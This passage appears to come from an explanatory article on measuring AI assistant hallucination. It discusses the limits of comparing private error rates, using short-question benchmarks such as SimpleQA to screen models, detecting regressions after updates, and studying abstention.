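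Hallucination rates from private tests can't be compared between firms, because their customers ask different things. A 5% rate at a washing-machine company and a 3% rate at a bank don't show which has the better assistant. This is a loss for regulators and anyone who wants a public ranking. It matters less to a company choosing between two suppliers, which can run both products on its own sample and grade them in the same way. Companies in one industry could also share a small set of questions and a definition of serious errors, and use them alongside their private tests.

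### When a short-question test is the right tool

Benchmarks of short questions with single answers are easy to run and grade, so they are useful for narrower jobs than estimating how often a deployed application hallucinates.

Short question-answering tests can be used to screen models. A company with a dozen candidates can't have engineers check hundreds of claims for each one. It could write 100 short questions about its own products, supply the relevant page with each, and drop the models that often misread it. SimpleQA without search would be a riskier screen for an assistant that works from manuals, because it tests what a model can recall from training.

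Short tests are also good for detecting sudden changes. Suppose the company asks the same 500 questions after its host updates some software. The assistant now gets 40 questions wrong that it previously got right, and gets 15 right that it previously got wrong. The error rate has risen by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company can tell that something has changed and that it should run the full evaluation, even if it doesn't know how the 500 questions relate to its traffic. If the error rate stays the same, however, the update could still have harmed longer conversations.

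SimpleQA is best for measuring what a model knows without search and how readily it guesses. Researchers who study abstention, for example by comparing plain questions with open-rubric prompts, need questions with one clear answer that models often don't know. The support company could use the same kind of test to learn how its assistant would behave if the search tool failed without an error message. It should write the questions about its own machines, since a model that admits it doesn't know when an album went Gold may still invent the meaning of an error code.
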